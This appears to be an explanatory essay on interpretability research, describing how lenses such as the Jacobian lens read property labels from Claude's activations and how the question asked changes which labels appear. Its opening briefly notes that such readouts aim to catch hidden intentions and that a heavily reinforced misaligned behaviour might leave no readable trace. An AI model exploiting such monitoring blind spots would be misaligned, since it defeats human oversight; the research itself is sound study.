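# How the task affects which text properties enter a language model's working representations

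## What it means for a model to encode, use or name a text property

A large language model is a neural network that predicts, word by word, how a text continues. Its predictions reflect many properties of the text that nobody points out to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave a model a passage in British spelling, and it continued with "colour", so it had picked up on the spelling. Researchers can now separately examine whether the model had also arrived at the word "British" internally. The answer depends largely on the question that came before the passage.

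A text property is a feature of a passage, such as its dialect, tense, register (how formal it is) or grammatical number, or the part of speech due next. The word that names such a feature ("British", "past", "plural", "adjective") is its property label. Fluent English speakers use many text properties correctly without thinking of the labels, and many could not give the labels if asked. It is an open question when a language model internally represents the label as well as the property, and what changes when it does.

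Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, read words out of a model's internal states partly to catch intentions that do not appear in its written output. This check would miss a behaviour that runs without any readable word attached. They acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour might leave no trace in the words they read if training has reinforced it often enough.

### From tokens to predictions

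*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to each candidate. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To produce text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process with the longer text. Answering a question works the same way, because a question makes certain words more likely to come next, and developers strengthen this effect by training the model further on questions and answers. So a model that names the tense of a passage and a model that continues the passage in that tense both produce their output by predicting the next word, and differ only in the text they start from.

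The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is usually a whole word, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook has 27 tokens.

The transformer, the standard design for large language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say the stack can have anywhere from 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Each takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it, so the vector gathers information as it moves up the stack. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation.

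The activation at the first layer holds little more than the token's identity. The layers after it add whatever the model computes about the text. A fixed matrix then converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction. The model's weights don't change while it runs, so if it tracks a passage's tense at all, the tense must be recoverable from the activations in some form.

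Attention is how context gets in. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to be plural because of "keys". A model that has got as far as "cabinet", a singular noun, can only predict "are" if information from the position of "keys" has reached it. In simplified form, the textbook writes the output of attention at position i as a weighted sum:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the sum runs over all positions j ≤ i

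Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ determines how much that position contributes to the sum. The network computes new weights for every text. It takes the dot product of one projection of the vector at i and another projection of the vector at j, then rescales the results so that the weights add up to one. In the full version, the sum uses a third projection of each xⱼ in place of xⱼ itself, and each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

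### Why the question comes before the passage

The condition j ≤ i in that sum means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models with this restriction are called causal, and the restriction determines how experiments on this subject can be run.

The restriction holds however many layers the model has. The input vector at position i depends only on token i and its place in the sequence. Suppose that at some layer the vector at every position j depends only on tokens 1 to j. The next layer computes its vector at position i from vectors at positions up to i, so that vector also depends only on tokens 1 to i. Repeating this step for each layer extends the result to the last one.

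Suppose a model reads the passage "She locked the shop and walked home" with one of two questions. A next-word question asks the model to continue the passage, which requires using a text property without naming it. A naming question asks for the property itself, here when the events take place. If the question follows the passage, the activations on "locked" and "walked" are identical under both questions, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The model can still answer correctly because attention at the question's tokens retrieves the information it needs from the passage. Any difference in activations between the two tasks begins at those tokens.

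If the question comes first, attention can carry information from it into the activations on every token of the passage. The activations on "locked" and "walked" may then differ between the two tasks although the words are the same. Gurnee and colleagues put the question first and, since the passage tokens match, attribute any difference at those positions to the question alone. The inference holds, but the difference could come from the question's wording as well as from the task it sets. One of their naming questions contains the phrase "part of speech", which might bring up grammatical terms by simple association.

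### Encoded, used, labelled, reported

Saying that a model "knows" a passage is in the past tense could be any of at least four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

A property is *encoded* if researchers can decode it from the model's activations. They usually do this with a linear probe, a direction or simple classifier built from labelled examples, such as past-tense and present-tense sentences. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, past-tense sentences raised a tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, so the activations distinguish the tenses. However, a probe may recover information that the model never uses.

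A property is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. The model continues a story about yesterday with "walked" where it would have continued a story about habits with "walks". Gurnee and colleagues found that next-word predictions respected the property in every one of their paired examples, and they conclude that the model had represented the property and put it to use. I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶i̶n̶c̶i̶p̶l̶e̶

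A model could continue a past-tense passage well without using any single representation of tense, because a run of verbs ending in "-ed" makes another one likely. A stricter test is to alter the suspected representation and check whether the continuation changes.

A property is *labelled* if its name is readable in the model's working representations, the small set of contents that the model can report and use flexibly. The main tool for reading these names is the Jacobian lens, which ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output them, now or later. "Past" was among the ten highest-ranked tokens at some positions in a passage when the model was asked when the events were set, but at no position when it was asked only for a continuation. Whether a property counts as labelled therefore depends on the instrument and the cut-off, since a label missing from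 the top ten might rank lower or take a form that the lens does not detect.

Finally, a property is *reported* if the model outputs its name, as when it answers "in the past" to a user who asks when the events take place. Reports are the easiest of the four to collect but the hardest to interpret. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which responds to the Anthropic study, cites earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it did an addition had little to do with how it had actually done it. Likewise, a model can name a tense correctly without its answer showing what guided its choice of verb forms a moment earlier.

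Encoding, labelling, use and reporting do not always occur together. The sentences that moved the tense probe by six standard deviations left "past" far down the lens ranking, so tense was encoded there but not labelled. When the model is asked to name a property, the label appears on the passage's tokens before the model outputs anything, so a property can be labelled before it is reported. A label can also be present without being used. The name of a passage's language appears even when the model only has to continue the passage, and the continuation does not depend on it.

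Tense and dialect behave differently from language in this respect. For the same text, their labels tend to appear under the naming question and to be absent or nearly absent under the next-word question. This pattern is task-gated entry, and it concerns only the third claim. The model's continuations fit the tense under the next-word question too, so a missing label doesn't show that the model has missed the property.

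### Where the word "workspace" comes from

The idea that a system can use information it cannot report is much older than language models. Dehaene and colleagues trace global workspace theory to Bernard Baars, who set it out in 1988. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. Occasionally, a piece of information passes from its own processor into a shared workspace, where all the others can read it. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache later worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux on a neural version, in which neurons with long-range connections amplify one representation and spread it across the cortex. Information in the workspace is available for speech, reasoning and the deliberate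 control of action, and this availability is called access consciousness.

Most processing never reaches the working representations, and according to the theory it doesn't need to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of people who speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. Continuing a passage in the right tense is one of the most practised things a language model does, and it is asked to name the tense much less often. The theory therefore suggests that "past" will stay out of the working representations when a model continues a passage and enter them when it names the tense. Dehaene and colleagues highlight a similar result, in which the fact that the next word should be an adjective enters the model's working representations when the task demands it.

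Strictly, the theory is only that routine processing does not need the workspace. The information involved could still sometimes end up there. The case of a passage's language is evidence against the stronger expectation that such information stays out of the workspace, but it is consistent with the theory.

The prediction also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task, for a language model, could be defined as one that does not depend on the workspace, which would make the prediction true by definition. It can be tested only if someone decides beforehand which tasks count as automatic, and they say they cannot predict this for an arbitrary computation.

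A transformer also does not closely resemble a brain. It has no obviously separate processors and none of the recurrent loops that sustain a thought in the cortex. Instead, the residual stream carries information up through the layers, and attention carries it to later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore claim that the two are similar in function but only partly similar in structure.

Access, in this sense, is a functional notion that concerns what a system can do with a piece of information. Whether the system has subjective experience is a further question, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Anthropic also writes that the results do not settle whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache go further and hold that being conscious of a piece of information is the same thing as its entering the workspace. However, they urge caution in comparing Claude with a human mind,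 since Claude lacks a body and an enduring memory of past episodes. The measurements of tense and dialect labels do not depend on which view is right.

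## Reading words from a model's internal activations

Gurnee and colleagues measured these labels with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout method that turns an activation into something a person can interpret. The J-lens ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how much the activation increases the model's tendency to output them, now or later.

At the last layer, the model produces this kind of ranking itself when it converts the activation into scores for the next token. Activations from earlier layers are harder to read because the remaining layers have not yet transformed them. The J-lens approximates all the remaining computation with a single matrix.

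### From a small change to a ranked list

Take the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, written h_ℓ,t. Change one of its numbers slightly and let the model run on. The final activation at position t will change, and because attention carries information forward, so will the final activations at later positions t′. If the initial change is small enough, the final changes are nearly proportional to it. The table of these proportions is a matrix called the Jacobian:

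∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation. If raising the j-th number by 0.01 raises the i-th by 0.02, the entry is 2. Positions before t don't contribute because the model is causal.

Each such matrix describes one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text resembling what language models train on, and averaged over all the sequences, all starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

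J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where E is the average over t, t′ ≥ t and the prompts

This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any text. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.) To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it had come out of the top of the model. They normalise it, which rescales the vector, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, the fixed matrix that gives every token a score:

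lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order. The rescaling doesn't change the order either, because it divides every token's score by the same positive number. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses this to reduce the ranking to a comparison of dot products. Each token has one fixed direction at each layer, its J-lens vector, and tokens are ranked only by the activation's dot product with their vectors. For example, "past" ranks high when the activation has a larger dot product with the "past" vector than with almost any other token's vector.

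### Why the average separates what could be said from what is being said

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two kinds of effect. An activation may make the model more likely to output a word wherever that word would fit, or it may do so only because of what is likely to come next in that particular text. Averaging Jacobians over many texts preserves the general effect and dilutes the text-specific one.

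As a toy example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, the first carrying past tense and the second carrying the label "past". Each unit of the first number adds 1 to the score of the verb that the story calls for, such as "walked" in a story about a walk or "sang" in a story about a choir, and nothing to the scores of other verbs. If the 1,000 prompts call for 1,000 different verbs, a unit of the first number adds an average of only 0.001 to the score of any one of them. Suppose also that each unit of the second number adds 1 to the score of "past" in every prompt, so its average effect is 1.

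Now take two activations from the story about a walk, (3, 0.1) and (3, 2), and ignore the normalisation step:

| Activation | Tense probe (reads the first number) | Model's own score for "walked" | J-lens score for "walked" | J-lens score for "past" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | 3 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.003 | 2 |

The model continues with "walked" in both cases, and a probe for tense gives the same reading for both activations. Only the second, (3, 2), also has a substantial score for the label. In the terms used earlier, both activations encode the tense and the model uses it both times, but only the second is labelled.

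The toy model assumes that the label's direction promotes the word "past" to the same degree in every context. In a real model, some direction might promote "past" only after a question about time. Averaging across contexts would dilute that direction just as it dilutes the effect on "walked", and the J-lens would miss a label that the model could report. This matters for task-gated entry because the question changes from one task to another.

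Why the average should produce sensible words at all is a separate mathematical question. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, answer it for an idealised case. Let f(h) be the average of the final activations at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the activation h. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

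where J_f is the Jacobian of f and Cov stands for covariance, which measures how quantities vary together. The right-hand side is the slope that a statistician would get by fitting the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. In this case, then, averaging the effects of many small changes gives the same matrix as a regression of the model's future outputs on its present activations. The J-lens readout is roughly a forecast of what the model will go on to output.

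Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a linear prediction can't capture a curved relationship. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from both sources in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrink towards the final layer. This fits the observation that J-lens readouts are mostly noise in early layers. The derivation also assumes that later outputs depend only on h, when they also depend on activations at other positions, so the forecast interpretation is an approximation even where the errors are small.

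The same analysis shows that although the average counts every pair of positions once, pairs with large Jacobians dominate the result. In Qwen3-8B, these were mainly pairs in which t′ was at or close to t, and pairs involving a few positions that strongly affected, or were strongly affected by, many others. The "now or later" in the average is therefore weighted towards the current position and those soon after it.

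When Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, words for known intermediate steps reached the top ten at more combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7 to 22.1 on average across six tasks. With only the top 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5. A word's absence from the top ten can depend on how the researchers built the lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried other variations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as holding the attention weights fixed or using the median instead of the mean, and found fairly consistent results.

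### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens refines a simpler method from 2020, the logit lens, which applies the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. Because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, this is equivalent to setting the updates from all later layers to zero. The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ replaced by the identity matrix.

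The logit lens works if every layer represents things in the same coordinates as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this assumption often fails. The further apart two layers were, the more the patterns of variation in their activations differed. In two of the models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top word in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had read.

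Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues wanted to track how that prediction develops from layer to layer, and the tuned lens did this clearly better than the logit lens.

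The tuned lens is less suited to finding words that the model uses on the way to an answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens readout moved from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, because a lens trained to match the model's output does best by giving the answer early.

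*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, includes a similar comparison on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a word that was known to the researchers but appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step factual questions, associations, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. The researchers chose one token position per prompt in advance and recorded the highest rank each lens gave the word there at any layer. They scored each lens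 by the share of words it ranked in the top k, summarised over a range of values of k.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and associations, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the readout position came just before a full stop or a line break, so predicting the next token produced no useful word.

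The J-lens directions also influenced the model more. On the multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Yet the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the directions that best reveal the steps towards an answer differ from those that best predict it.

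When a model is continuing a past-tense story, a tuned lens would probably show mostly candidates for the next word, so the absence of "past" from its readout would mean little. The J-lens is more likely to show the label. However, the six sets tested intermediate reasoning steps that the model needs in order to answer, and each step had a single-token name. A high score on those sets doesn't establish how reliably the J-lens detects the name of a grammatical feature.

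### The J-space

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Weighted sums of these vectors can therefore typically reproduce any activation, in many different ways. If working representations were defined as any such sum, every activation in the model would qualify.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore add two restrictions. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. In a two-dimensional model with three J-lens vectors and a limit of one vector at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. With a limit of two, it would also include the wedges between pairs of rays. In a real model, it is a vast collection of such wedges, or cones, in thousands of dimensions. *J-Space* points out that it is not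 a vector space in the mathematical sense. In the three-ray example, adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point on neither.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with an algorithm that selects J-lens vectors. To estimate how many vectors are in use, they added vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the model. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside the J-space.

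Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, the readout filled with words from that category. After the first few items, nearly the whole list was present, including words the model hadn't reached. A property label may therefore have to compete with unrelated content for a small number of places.

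The J-space is also a stricter test of whether a word is present than the ranking is. Suppose the J-lens vectors for "past", "previous" and "earlier" point in similar directions. An activation that extends along one of them will raise all three words in the ranking, although a sparse sum may need only one of the vectors. A word can therefore rank near the top even if its vector is not part of the J-space component. The experiments that compare questions use the ranking.

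### Locating the workspace layers

The J-lens produces a ranking at every layer, but the rankings are not equally meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues identify a middle band, from about layer 38 to layer 92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the workspace layers. They first compared the layout of the J-lens vectors (which tokens' vectors lie close together) between every pair of layers. The layers fell into three blocks, with layouts that were similar within each block but differed between blocks.

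Several other measurements put the boundaries in about the same places:

- The readouts are close to random in the first third of the model. They then become sharply peaked, with a few tokens scoring far above the rest, until the last few layers.
- The same top word tends to persist across neighbouring token positions in the middle layers. In the early and final layers, it changes from token to token about as often as chance would predict.
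- The J-lens vectors occupy only a few dimensions in the early layers and spread out over many more at the start of the middle band.
- The top words rarely match the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers, where the readout turns into the upcoming output.

All of these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the early layers might only seem empty because of a flaw in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. They varied the blend from all of one country to all of the other, and measured where the activation at each layer lay between those two extremes. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about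 layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold, which is consistent with the model representing a single interpretation.

This is good evidence that something changes in the model near the lower boundary. But the switch sharpened gradually, mostly between layers 21 and 42. The test also doesn't show that earlier layers contain no reportable words. *R-Lens* (Blank et al., 2026) changed how the Jacobians are calculated and obtained clearer readouts from early layers, including relevant concepts that the J-lens missed. At least some of the apparent emptiness of early layers therefore comes from the J-lens.

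The upper boundary is also uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues say they located it somewhat after the fact and have no principled way to separate a word the model is working with from a word it is about to output. This uncertainty matters less for a label such as "adjective" than for a verb, because a model continuing a story is unlikely to output "adjective" next.

### Labels longer than one token

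The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name things whose names are a single token. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario involving blackmail, the lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext", and a person had to guess the whole word. In Gong and colleagues' example from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, "black" ranks eighth while the model is working out "black hole", but the same fragment could belong to "black coffee". Adding the tokens' vectors together doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum.

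The J-lens can display "past" and "adjective" because each fits in one token. A property such as free indirect speech has no single-token name, so its absence from a J-lens readout would not be informative.

Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to longer words with the template lens. They compiled a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word without using it. They then ran the model on the passages and averaged its activations at the last token, just before the word would appear. Write μ_w for this average for the word w, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages. The template for w at a given layer is

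t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The subtraction removes whatever the passages for all words have in common. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations generally vary a lot, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that distinguishes contexts where the model is about to output w from other contexts. If the activations were Gaussian, this direction would approximate a J-lens vector, by the same identity that Yan and colleagues use.

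Gurnee and colleagues tested each lens on 126 multi-step questions, measuring how often it placed the unstated intermediate word in its top ten. The J-lens did well on one-token words but got much worse as words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. In the blackmail scenario, the template lens produced the full word "blackmail".

The template lens requires choosing a vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, and a small set of words kept appearing in its readouts where they seemed irrelevant. A variant called the oracle lens produces free-form phrases without a fixed vocabulary, but it requires training two additional models.

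Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, has the model complete them into candidate phrases, and scores each phrase against the original activation. They tested it on five open models with 2,400 prompts that each hinted at a phrase without stating it. Concept Lens placed the phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because Concept Lens never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates by hand, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. A longer label can therefore be missing from a Concept Lens readout because the search did not try it.

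### When a label counts as present

In the experiments that compare questions, Gurnee and colleagues treat a label as present at a token position if it ranks among the top ten J-lens tokens in the workspace layers, and they count the positions in the passage where this happens. For the next word's part of speech, they accept "adj" as well as "adjective".

A label is unlikely to pass this test by chance. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, 14 of them in the workspace band, so a 30-token passage would give 420 combinations of layer and position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a randomly ranked token would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the top ten at each combination, or about 0.04 expected appearances in the whole passage. Real rankings aren't random, because related words can raise each other's rankings, but a label that appears at several positions almost certainly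 reflects something in the activations.

A label's absence from the top ten is weaker evidence, as the toy model illustrates. Suppose that the tenth-ranked word at some position has a score of 1. The activation (3, 0.1) then correctly counts as unlabelled and (3, 2) as labelled. But (3, 0.9) also counts as unlabelled and (3, 1.1) as labelled, although they hardly differ. A question that moves a label from rank 11 to rank 9 changes the count as much as one that moves it from rank 50,000 to rank 1.

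A word's rank also depends on the scores of all the other words. If a different question raises the score of the tenth-ranked word from 1 to 2.5, the label drops out of the top ten for the activation (3, 2), even though the label's score is unchanged. This could well happen in practice, because a next-word question may fill the top of the ranking with candidates for the next word. The label would then seem to have left the working representations, when other words had only scored higher. Researchers can check for this by recording the label's score along with its rank. Gurnee and colleagues describe computing such a score by taking the dot product of the activation with one chosen J-lens vector, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

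The choice of words to look for also affects the count. A model might represent a passage's tense through "yesterday" or "earlier", or its dialect through "UK", and a count restricted to "past" or "British" would miss this. A longer list would catch more of these cases but also produce more accidental matches. It could also pick up the passage's content, since "yesterday" may rank high only because the story takes place yesterday.

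The cut-off differs between experiments in the same study, from the top ten for tense, dialect and similar properties to the top three for the name of a passage's language and the number of characters in a line. A label ranked fifth would count as present in the first group and absent in the second, so the counts can't be compared directly across properties. Comparing results for two questions about the same passage avoids this problem, because the label and the cut-off stay the same.

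## Experiments that change the question and keep the text

The most direct evidence that the task affects whether a text property enters a model's working representations comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They put either a next-word question or a naming question before the same short passage, then counted the passage tokens at which the property's label reached the J-lens's top ten in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

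In related experiments, the prompt explicitly instructs the model what to hold in mind. Here, the next-word question gives the model no reason to think about the word "adjective" and no instruction to avoid it.

### What the shared passage rules out

Because the passage stays the same, any difference in the activations on its tokens must come from the question. The J-lens applies the same matrices in both cases, so it can't introduce a difference. Chance has almost no effect either, because the model starts sampling words at random only after it has read the passage. If a label appears at three positions under one question and at none under the other, a second run should give the same counts.

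However, any effect on the text's representations comes from the whole question, including features the researchers aren't studying. A longer question, for example, moves the passage later in the sequence.

The question can also have effects outside the passage. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments on two open models, Apertus and OLMo 2, that swapped activations between each model's versions from before and after fine-tuning. When the question came before the text, swapping the activations on the question's tokens transferred 18–53% of the difference between versions in three of four cases. A count restricted to the passage misses anything that happens on the question's tokens or at the point where the model answers.

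### The six properties

For part of speech, the passage breaks off where the grammar calls for an adjective. When given the next-word question, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the top ten at any position. When the same passage followed the naming question, "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?", adjective labels appeared at three positions, and the model answered "adjective".

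The tense passage, as described earlier, showed "past" only under the naming question.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison for dialect (British or American spelling), register, the grammatical number of an upcoming clause, and tone. They describe all four results together, without a separate count for each.

| Property | Answer to the next-word question | Positions with the label under the next-word question | Positions with the label under the naming question |
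|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "unacceptable" | 0 | 3 |
| Tense | fits the past tense | 0 | some |
| Dialect | "colour" | few or none | several |
| Register | fits the register | few or none | several |
| Grammatical number | "abstained" | few or none | several |
| Tone | fits the tone | few or none | several |

"Few or none" is a weaker result than zero, because it implies that at least one of the last four labels reached the top ten somewhere in its passage even though the task did not call for it. Such a label appears whether or not the question calls for it, and the question only changes how often. Even a few positions could affect the model's output, because attention at later tokens can retrieve information from a single earlier one.

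In all six cases, the answer to the next-word question fitted the property, but some answers are better evidence than others that the model was using it. "Colour" is good evidence that the model was following the British spelling, because American writers leave out the "u". "Abstained" is weaker evidence for number, because it has the same form in "the senator abstained" and "the senators abstained", so the model could have produced it without tracking whether the clause was plural.

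### How far six passages go

The experiments use one passage per property. A second run would give the same counts, so the uncertainty is whether other passages would give similar results.

All six comparisons went in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen 1 time in 64. But that figure holds only if the researchers chose the passages before seeing the results, and people usually choose illustrative examples because they illustrate the point well. Gurnee and colleagues used more passages for other questions in the same study, with eight for the names of languages and 11 for line lengths.

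Other researchers have nevertheless relied on these examples. In their commentary, Dehaene and colleagues treat the adjective case as an analogue of conscious access in humans. Contributors from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, cite the tense case as evidence that even implicit task demands affect the J-space. Both points rest on a single passage. Anthropic's code repository for the study, *jacobian-lens*, contains prompt sets for replicating the experiments, and others could extend these sets with new passages and questions.

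Comparing two questions also doesn't show which of them causes the difference. The naming question might bring the label in, or the next-word question might keep out a label that would otherwise be there. For tense, the first is more likely, because "past" ranked far down the J-lens list for ordinary past-tense sentences even without a next-word question. For the other properties, a third run with a neutral instruction before the passage would help distinguish the two explanations.

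A next-word question could keep a label out of the model's working representations by giving the model other work to do. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having the model copy a fixed sentence while it concentrated on two things. When these were two concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, and one was in the readout's top ten at a token, the other was there too with a probability of 0.46. That is close to the 0.53 in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and solve an arithmetic problem, the probability was 0.09, against 0.29 in the control.

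Predicting a word may be more like solving a problem than holding a concept in mind. If so, it could displace a label from the tokens where the model is making the prediction, but it is less likely to remove the label from the entire passage. In the experiment, the concept still came near the top of the readout at some point in almost as many trials as when the model had no arithmetic to do. The rate for the arithmetic answer fell more, from 95% to 72%.

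### When mentioning a concept is enough

One of the naming questions contains the phrase "part of speech", which might be enough to bring "adjective" into the readout regardless of what the model is asked to do with the passage. This is the priming objection, named after the psychological finding that people think of a word more easily after seeing a related one.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues instructed the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the J-lens partway through "crookedly", at the token "ook". "Orange" was the top word over a range of layers, and "lemon" also appeared. Words for the mental activity itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery", appeared in between. In the last layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

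In a second task, the model copied the same sentence while working out 3² − 2. At the same token, the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

The researchers ran many trials of each task with several types of instruction. For the first two tasks, they counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at least once, at any layer and position. This is stricter than the top-ten rule in the paired-question experiment. The rate of positive trials was close to zero when the prompt contained no instruction about the target. With an instruction to focus on the target, the rate was substantial and tended to be higher in larger Claude models.

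The comparison that matters for priming has four types of instruction, each with five to eight wordings:

- *Focus* asks the model to concentrate on the concept while it writes.
- *Mention* names the concept somewhere in the prompt and asks nothing of the model.
- *Don't think* forbids the thought, for example with "whatever you do, do not think about X".
- *Ignore* describes the concept as irrelevant to the task.

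In the concept and arithmetic tasks, the target appeared in the readout on most trials when the prompt merely mentioned it, and explicitly asking the model to focus on it raised the rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about it produced about the same rate as mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the rate well below that level in every model, though not to zero.

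The results for counting characters were different, and depended heavily on wording. In Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true length of the line 14% to 56% of the time across the wordings of the focus instruction. These were all meant as the same request, and included a direct request to count the characters and a vaguer one to figure out the column number. The paired-question experiment used only one wording per question for each property, so an unusually effective or ineffective wording would go unnoticed.

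Studies with other methods also find that models still represent a concept they were told not to think about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study from Anthropic, measured how strongly models represented a word while they wrote an unrelated sentence. All the models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and most did so when told not to. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the output.

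In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers could recover a concept from a model's activations most easily when the prompt mentioned it, somewhat less easily when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far less easily when the concept was absent. The J-lens results also show a large gap between presence and absence, but they differ slightly on suppression, because the J-lens readout was almost the same whether the prompt forbade a thought or mentioned it.

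In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention a concept and then added various kinds of distracting text. The concept rebounded immediately after the instruction. Longer distractors made the rebound stronger, while repetitive ones helped the models suppress it. In the paired-question experiment, the passage comes between the question and most of the readouts. If the passage acts like a distractor, a label primed by the question could still be present many tokens later.

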